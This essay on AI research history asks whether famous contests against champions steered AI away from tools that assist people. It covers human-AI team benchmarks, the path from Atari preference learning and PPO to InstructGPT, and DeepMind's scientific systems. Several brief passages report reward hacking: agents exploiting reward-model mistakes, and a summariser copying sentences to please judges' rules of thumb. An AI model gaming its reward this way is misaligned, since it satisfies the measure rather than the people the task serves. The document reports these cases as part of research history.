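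Kulveit and colleagues recommend testing the same people under several conditions, which removes some of the noise. They also suggest treating the variety among users as part of the test, since a good partner should adapt to different people. Statistical adjustment can also help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed answers from 667 ChatBench participants to estimate each person's ability alone and with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. The two abilities correlated at about 0.64 in the group measured most precisely, so testing people alone beforehand wouldn't fully account for how well they use AI. Even after these adjustments, the margins of error overlapped for the estimated gains from Llama (16 percentage points) and GPT-4o (24 points).

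Simulated people are cheaper than real ones but may be poor substitutes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that language models posing as users probably understate the tiredness, emotion, bias and variety of real people, so they would use them only for early screening. The Kolab recordings support this caution. When Hayati and colleagues asked models to predict whether professionals would adopt, modify or reject a contribution, GPT-6 scored 51.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The models also tended to overestimate how satisfied people were, and their predictions had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.08 with the actual ratings.

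A model that is bad at predicting someone's reaction from a recording is unlikely to be reliable at playing that person in a simulation, although the tasks differ. The risk grows if developers train systems to score well with simulated users, because the systems may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes. Even in Overcooked, where the imitation players came from real human games, the advantage of training with them shrank when people took part.

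Another difficulty is that tasks can stop needing a person. Luo and colleagues admit that whether a task requires collaboration depends on the models available. They chose their tasks using models from mid-2025, and coding agents have improved so much since then that some of the tasks may no longer require it. They see this as a way to track which tasks still benefit from having a person involved. In Haupt and Brynjolfsson's terms, ∂f/∂L would fall towards zero as the person's time stopped making a difference.

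*Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. METR found it hard to recruit people to work without AI, and this comparison doesn't need them. Testing the new model by itself as well would show whether the person still contributes anything.

Some tasks will need a person no matter how capable models become. In the flight example, the agent needed to know which cabin the customer wanted and whether it had permission to change the booking. A more intelligent agent might guess the cabin, but it would still need permission. Benchmarks built around such tasks should stay useful longer than those built around tasks that models currently do badly.

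### What laboratories report

Team scores are not a standard part of model releases. Wu, Pappu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, report measurements of individual models. Kulveit and colleagues ask developers to publish both a new model's solo scores and results on how well people work with it.

Safety testing comes closest to scoring a person and a machine together. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a test of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon in essence tests both the person and the AI, except that a high score is a sign of danger. They also cite Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, which classified 52 per cent of tasks as augmenting people in 2026, up from 47 per cent in 2025. Those figures don't measure whether people did better work with Claude.

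## Whether contests or other causes set the direction

Developers still advertise their models mostly by what the models can do alone, and the champion matches may be one reason. But researchers could have come to focus on solo performance without the matches, because solo tests are easy to run, because AI began as an attempt to reproduce human abilities, or because companies pay for software that saves wages. Knowing what changed when a match took place would help separate these causes.

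### Papers, money and computers

A good study would compare a topic that a match made famous with a similar topic that it didn't affect. If C is the first topic's share of all AI papers and D is the second's, a simple estimate of the match's effect is

(C after − C before) − (D after − D before).

Suppose the first topic rose from 5 to 12 per cent of papers while the second rose from 5 to 9 per cent. The study would attribute 3 percentage points of the first topic's growth to the match instead of 7, because the second topic's growth suggests that the other 4 would have occurred without it. To test the displacement claim, the study would also have to count papers on assistance. Nobody seems to have published such a study for chess, Go or any other contest.

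The closest thing to direct evidence on whether contests set the direction of AI research is an MIT Technology Review article, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019). It tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large online archive from 1993 to November 2018. Mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly in the last few years of that period, and Hao attributes the rise to AlphaGo.

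Hao dates the turning point to October 2015, when AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. Hao mistakenly states that it beat the world champion, and DeepMind didn't announce the result until January 2016. The bigger problem is that other developments at about the same time could also explain the change. DeepMind had published its Atari results in 2013 and 2015, graphics processors were improving, and in 2016 OpenAI released free software for reinforcement learning experiments. The count also doesn't separate research on winning from research on helping, since some of the work that led to today's chatbots used reinforcement learning too.

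The evidence about funding is more direct. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the South Korean government announced plans to invest $863 million in AI two days after Lee Sedol's match. The president, Park Geun-hye, credited the "AlphaGo shock" with persuading the country that AI was important. Officials had probably planned some of the programme already, since governments rarely design one that large in two days. The announcement is still good evidence that a match can attract funding to AI. But because the money was for AI in general, the announcement isn't evidence that the match drew funding away from assistance.

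Emails from 2017 show how a contest affected OpenAI, which published them during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders (OpenAI, 2024). In June 2017 another founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that every Dota experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the team was still working on the simpler one-on-one game. He wanted ten times as many graphics processors within two months. In July he proposed increasing the number from 600 to 5,000, which he expected to cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

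OpenAI's bot beat leading professionals at the one-against-one game that August, and Musk wrote to his colleagues that this was "the triggering event" for the organisation's next step. But the founders had been discussing a change to a for-profit structure since July, so the win can't have started those talks. Both sides in the dispute had reasons to choose their documents carefully, but they agree that Dota increased OpenAI's demand for computing. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Musk's lawyers told the court he had phoned Microsoft's chief executive to ask for a discount on computing for the project.

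Berner and colleagues report that the system that eventually beat the world champions used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day, so the total was about 7 × 10²² calculations.

It is much less clear that Dota took anything from work on assisting people. Sutskever's June update covers Dota, robotics, self-play and learning new games, but not tools for people. But that same month, two OpenAI researchers and four colleagues elsewhere published a method for training systems from human feedback. Each of their Atari experiments needed one rented graphics processor for about a day, so this work hardly competed with Dota for computers. It may have competed for people's attention, but the emails don't show how staff divided their time.

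The emails give more evidence of why OpenAI wanted a victory. In February 2016 Musk asked for a result within six to nine months that would make "key talent around the world" take notice. In July 2017 he and Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed to announce the Dota result around The International, the game's biggest tournament. Recruitment and publicity were therefore part of the plan, as publicity had been for IBM.

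In public, OpenAI gave a scientific reason. Its *Dota 2* (2017) called the win a step towards systems that achieve "well-defined goals in messy, complicated situations involving real humans". GeekWire reported that Brockman's example of a task such systems might learn was "being a surgeon". He could equally have chosen helping a surgeon. His choice fits the steering claim, but it was a single remark after a match.

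### Other reasons to build machines that work alone

The rival explanations make different predictions, so the history can help to choose between them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Contests directed research | Work on solo winning grows after famous matches, and assistance grows more slowly | Reinforcement learning grew after AlphaGo; nobody has measured the effect on assistance |
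| Solo tests are cheap | Researchers prefer solo tests even without a champion, and work with people grows when it gets cheaper | Fits speech recognition, Hanabi and learning from human feedback |
| AI set out to reproduce human abilities | Researchers choose tasks that people already do, with or without a contest | Fits the choice of tasks, but not the systems that ignored human examples |
| Companies want to save wages | Businesses automate tasks whether or not anyone holds a contest | Fits many business plans, but many popular products assist people |

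In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), the games researcher Julian Togelius explains that he chose games because experiments are quicker and easier to run in them than on robots. He had planned to build robots that learned from their mistakes, but a robot might need thousands of attempts at a task, each lasting a few minutes, and it would usually break down along the way. At three minutes each, 1,000 attempts take 50 hours. A computer can play millions of moves of a board game in a second, and many video games can run much faster than normal speed.

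Researchers also don't need to find opponents for zero-sum games, because a program can play against itself. Sutskever wrote in his June 2017 email that self-play gives researchers "something out of nothing", because simple rules can require very complex strategies.

Ease of testing explains cases that contests can't. DARPA's speech competitions scored systems working alone, with no human opponent. More than half of the image-question benchmarks in one survey gave no human baseline. Researchers also went back to self-play scores in Hanabi, a game they had chosen to study cooperation. The two causes aren't fully separate, though. A game that computers can play quickly is easier to turn into a contest, and a famous contest gives researchers another reason to choose that game.

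The goal of reproducing human abilities is older than any of the matches. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* that researchers have copied human abilities ever since, partly to answer philosophers who listed things computers would never do. Human tasks also make convenient student projects because people have already shown that they can be done, while a task that neither people nor machines have done may be impossible.

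On this account, the contests resulted from the field's goals, and researchers would have tried to equal human abilities even without contests. The account explains why they worked on chess, speech and recognising objects. It fits their methods less well, since AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and played better than a network trained to imitate experts. Brynjolfsson quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, describing a program's chess as "almost alien". Researchers often wanted a machine to do what people do but did not care whether it did so in the same way.

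Brynjolfsson argues that businesses have their own reasons to replace people. Wages are the largest cost in most companies, and a manager can automate one task without reorganising everything around it. The company can also easily test the result by comparing the machine's work with the employee's. If these reasons are the main cause, companies would have paid for automation even without contests such as Kasparov's matches against computers.

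But businesses can also profit from making workers more productive. Brynjolfsson points out that median hourly pay has grown more than tenfold since 1820, largely because of better tools. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. To show the limits of automation, Brynjolfsson imagines machines that did every job in ancient Greece. People would have had unlimited pottery and carts, but none of the goods and medicines invented later.

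Automating an entire job is also difficult. Reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks that radiologists do, and a study Brynjolfsson co-wrote looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding predates today's language models, which can do far more. *The Turing Trap* is an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how much money went to automation and how much to assistance. Without such figures, nobody can say how much of the field's direction came from markets and how much from contests.

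### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Game research has also contributed to assistants. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems for goals that are hard to express as a score, such as scrambling an egg. They tested their method on Atari games and simulated robots. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
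2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices.
3. The agent trains to increase the reward that this network predicts, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards for the two clips. The chance that the person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the first clip's reward is one unit higher than the second's, the person should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, and the mathematics is the same, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. The formula came from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, rather than from chess.

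With 700 comparisons from people, agents learned most of the simulated robot tasks nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviour that had no score. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do repeated backflips. In the racing game Enduro, where players normally score by overtaking, they used people's comparisons to train an agent to drive level with the other cars instead.

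The method made human feedback affordable. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Having a person judge every action would have taken roughly a thousand times as much human effort. People still had to give feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

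In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined human preferences with examples of people playing and tested the method on nine games. The agents became superhuman at two of them without using the game's own score. The researchers also saw agents exploit mistakes in the reward model.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a model to continue a text in a cheerful or descriptive style. A model trained on 60,000 comparisons to write summaries learned to copy whole sentences from the original. The people judging the summaries liked them, possibly because they judged by simple rules of thumb that the model had learned to satisfy.

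Assistants also took a training algorithm from this research. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For each action the agent tried, let A be how much better it turned out than expected, and let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. The most common version of PPO maximises the average of

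min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A],

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits. If ε is 0.2, the agent gets no extra credit for making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier in one round of training. This prevents a few lucky results from changing its behaviour too much, so the programmer can safely use the same data for several updates.

PPO appeared a month after the preference paper, which had used two older algorithms. It predated OpenAI Five, so the Dota contest didn't produce it. Berner and colleagues tried several algorithms for Dota, and PPO was the first to make progress. The contest did show that PPO worked at a very large scale.

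OpenAI then combined PPO with human feedback to train InstructGPT, described in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, which OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. The contractors then ranked answers from the resulting models, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings and used PPO to train the language model to increase the predicted reward. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods with small differences in how it collected the data.

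These projects had few researchers in common. The Dota paper lists 25 researchers and the InstructGPT paper lists 20, with no one on both, although the five who introduced PPO include one from each paper. Two of the InstructGPT researchers, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, had co-written the 2017 preference paper.

Research on games therefore contributed a good deal to ChatGPT, but matches against champions contributed less. Atari was a benchmark that researchers ran on their own computers. DeepMind compared its Atari scores with a human baseline, but human feedback could work without a program first beating a champion. Ouyang and colleagues also cite earlier uses of human feedback in translation and dialogue, so researchers might have reached something similar without Atari, though perhaps later.

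### What DeepMind's scientific systems took from Go

DeepMind has often presented its scientific work as a continuation of AlphaGo. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Hassabis (2026) recalled deciding there that the technology was ready for science. The first target was protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids.

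AlphaFold 2, which largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, and it compared related proteins to infer which parts were likely to be close together. It didn't use self-play or AlphaGo's kind of search. Hassabis's essay describes AlphaFold as what DeepMind did next, but doesn't name any method that AlphaFold took from AlphaGo. The Go project did contribute experienced people. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, as did Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar. The Go project probably also contributed money and confidence, but these are hard to measure.

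The connection to DeepMind's work on mathematics is much closer. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. What remains to be proved corresponds to the position on the board, each step of the argument is a move, and the system wins when the computer accepts the finished proof. A language model suggests steps, and AlphaZero's methods of search and reinforcement learning identify which ones work. There is no opponent, but the result is as clear and as easy to check as a win at Go.

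AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's general model Gemini reached gold standard the next year with an approach that Hassabis describes as inspired by AlphaGo, which is a looser claim than the one about AlphaProof. He also compares AlphaGo's search for moves to the search for better algorithms by AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, but this may be only an analogy. Hassabis heads DeepMind, so he has an obvious interest in making the match look fruitful.

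AlphaGo's methods suit proofs and programs because a computer can check whether they work. There is no such check for help with writing a difficult letter, and this kind of assistance has depended more on learning from human feedback, a method developed with Atari games.

### Chess, Go, robot football and proteins

If contests in general led to narrow machines that win alone, different contests should have had similar results. These four didn't.

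| Contest | Human opponent | What helped entrants win | What other people could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Yes | Deep search and fast hardware | Analysis engines and some search techniques |
| Computer Go | Yes | Search by sampling, then self-play | Study programs and methods later used for proofs |
| RoboCup, for football-playing robots | Planned for 2050 | Vision, movement and teamwork | Skills in controlling groups of robots |
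| CASP, for predicting protein structures | No champion to beat | Accuracy on proteins the entrants hadn't seen | AlphaFold's predictions |

Chess and Go are both zero-sum games, and work on each ended in a celebrated match between a machine and a human champion. The machines' methods differed mainly because of the games themselves. Berner and colleagues estimate that a typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go. A full search four moves deep, counting both sides' moves, reaches about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go also lacks a way to judge who is ahead that is as simple as counting pawns and queens in chess.

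Programmers could therefore keep improving their chess programs with the same methods, but those methods didn't work as well in Go. Plaat recalls that Go programs were stuck at the level of strong amateurs for years. Go programmers first had success with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by sampling ways the game might continue, and then with neural networks that learned from play. AlphaZero later showed that these methods could have improved chess programs too, but chess programmers already had methods that won.

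Togelius reports that Monte Carlo tree search also did very well in a video-game competition in which programs had to play ten games their programmers had never seen. The organisers designed it this way because programmers in ordinary competitions often learned the game better than their programs did. In a car-racing competition, the early winners used neural networks to keep the car on the track. Later, most of the best entries used simple hand-written rules for steering and learned only the shape of the track. They drove better, but researchers learned less from them about how a machine could learn to drive.

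RoboCup, perhaps the most ambitious human-versus-machine contest, has held competitions since 1997 and aims for humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by the middle of this century. Yet its organisers have also run competitions for rescue robots and household helpers. In 2013 they introduced games in which robots from different universities had to play on the same side without practising together. In one league, judges also gave individual robots marks for teamwork. These games tested cooperation with unfamiliar teammates several years before researchers proposed Hanabi for that purpose, although the teammates were other robots.

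At least one RoboCup team's experience led to robots that people work with every day. Raffaello D'Andrea, who led Cornell University's winning teams, co-founded Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva's robots bring shelves to warehouse workers, who pick out the items. Whether the robots count as assistance depends on which part of the job one looks at, because they replace the walking but not the picking.

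CASP has run every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, P₂ is the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 scores about 84. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

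Some expert groups in CASP adjusted their predictions by hand, but the goal was to match the laboratory result rather than to beat an expert. The scoring doesn't test whether a biologist can use the prediction. CASP is therefore a solo test by the standards of the previous section, but AlphaFold still became a tool that, according to Hassabis, more than 3 million researchers have used.

AlphaFold became useful because scientists already wanted protein structures, which could take months or years to measure. A prediction saves them that work and lets them move on to designing a drug or studying a disease. AlphaFold does one task in a person's place and so helps them with a larger one. Most contest games aren't part of a larger task, because nobody needs a finished game of Go as a starting point for something else. This is an objection to researchers' choice of tasks, and adding a human teammate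 to the test wouldn't address it.

These are only four cases, and they differ in much more than their rules. For instance, proteins matter to medicine whether or not anyone holds a contest, so CASP had an advantage over chess from the start. The comparison is enough to reject the idea that contests always lead to narrow or useless systems, but not to show how much difference a human opponent makes.

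### The popularity of assistants

The most obvious evidence against the claim that contests steered AI development is that the most widely used AI products are assistants. In July 2017, OpenAI's Sutskever hoped to find the algorithm for human-level AI by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation". Five years later, the company became famous for a chatbot whose abilities came mostly from predicting human writing. The Dota contest had brought in money and computers, but it evidently didn't commit the company to building machines that win games.

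GPT-3 was available in 2020, and OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. The delay looks more like ordinary research time than neglect, because OpenAI had been training language models from human feedback since 2019. One could argue that researchers should have turned to assistance sooner, since the additional training made the model much more helpful and took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days to train the largest model with PPO, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 and 770 for OpenAI Five.

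Developers still rank and train assistants largely on tasks the model does alone. Company announcements focus on mathematics and coding, and much of the training rewards answers that a program can check. Even when people give feedback, they usually act only as judges. A contractor compares two finished answers to someone else's question and never learns whether the advice worked. So people can use a model as an assistant even though its developer mostly trained and tested it on working alone.

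Ouyang and colleagues found direct evidence that public benchmarks were a poor guide to what users wanted. They trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks and compared them with a baseline version trained on example answers written by contractors. People preferred the versions trained on public tasks to the baseline less than 30 per cent of the time, but preferred InstructGPT to it 73 per cent of the time. Customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up less than a fifth of their requests.

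This mismatch between benchmarks and real requests supports a version of the steering claim in which leaderboards, rather than matches against champions, pulled research away from what people needed. It fits at least as well with the explanation that researchers worked on what was easy to score, because they had chosen many of the benchmark tasks for their convenient answer keys. Once real requests were available for comparison, it took only one project to discover the mismatch.

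Training on human feedback lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. If that loss had been unavoidable, developers would have had to choose between a high leaderboard ranking and a more helpful product. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, and people liked the resulting answers just as much.
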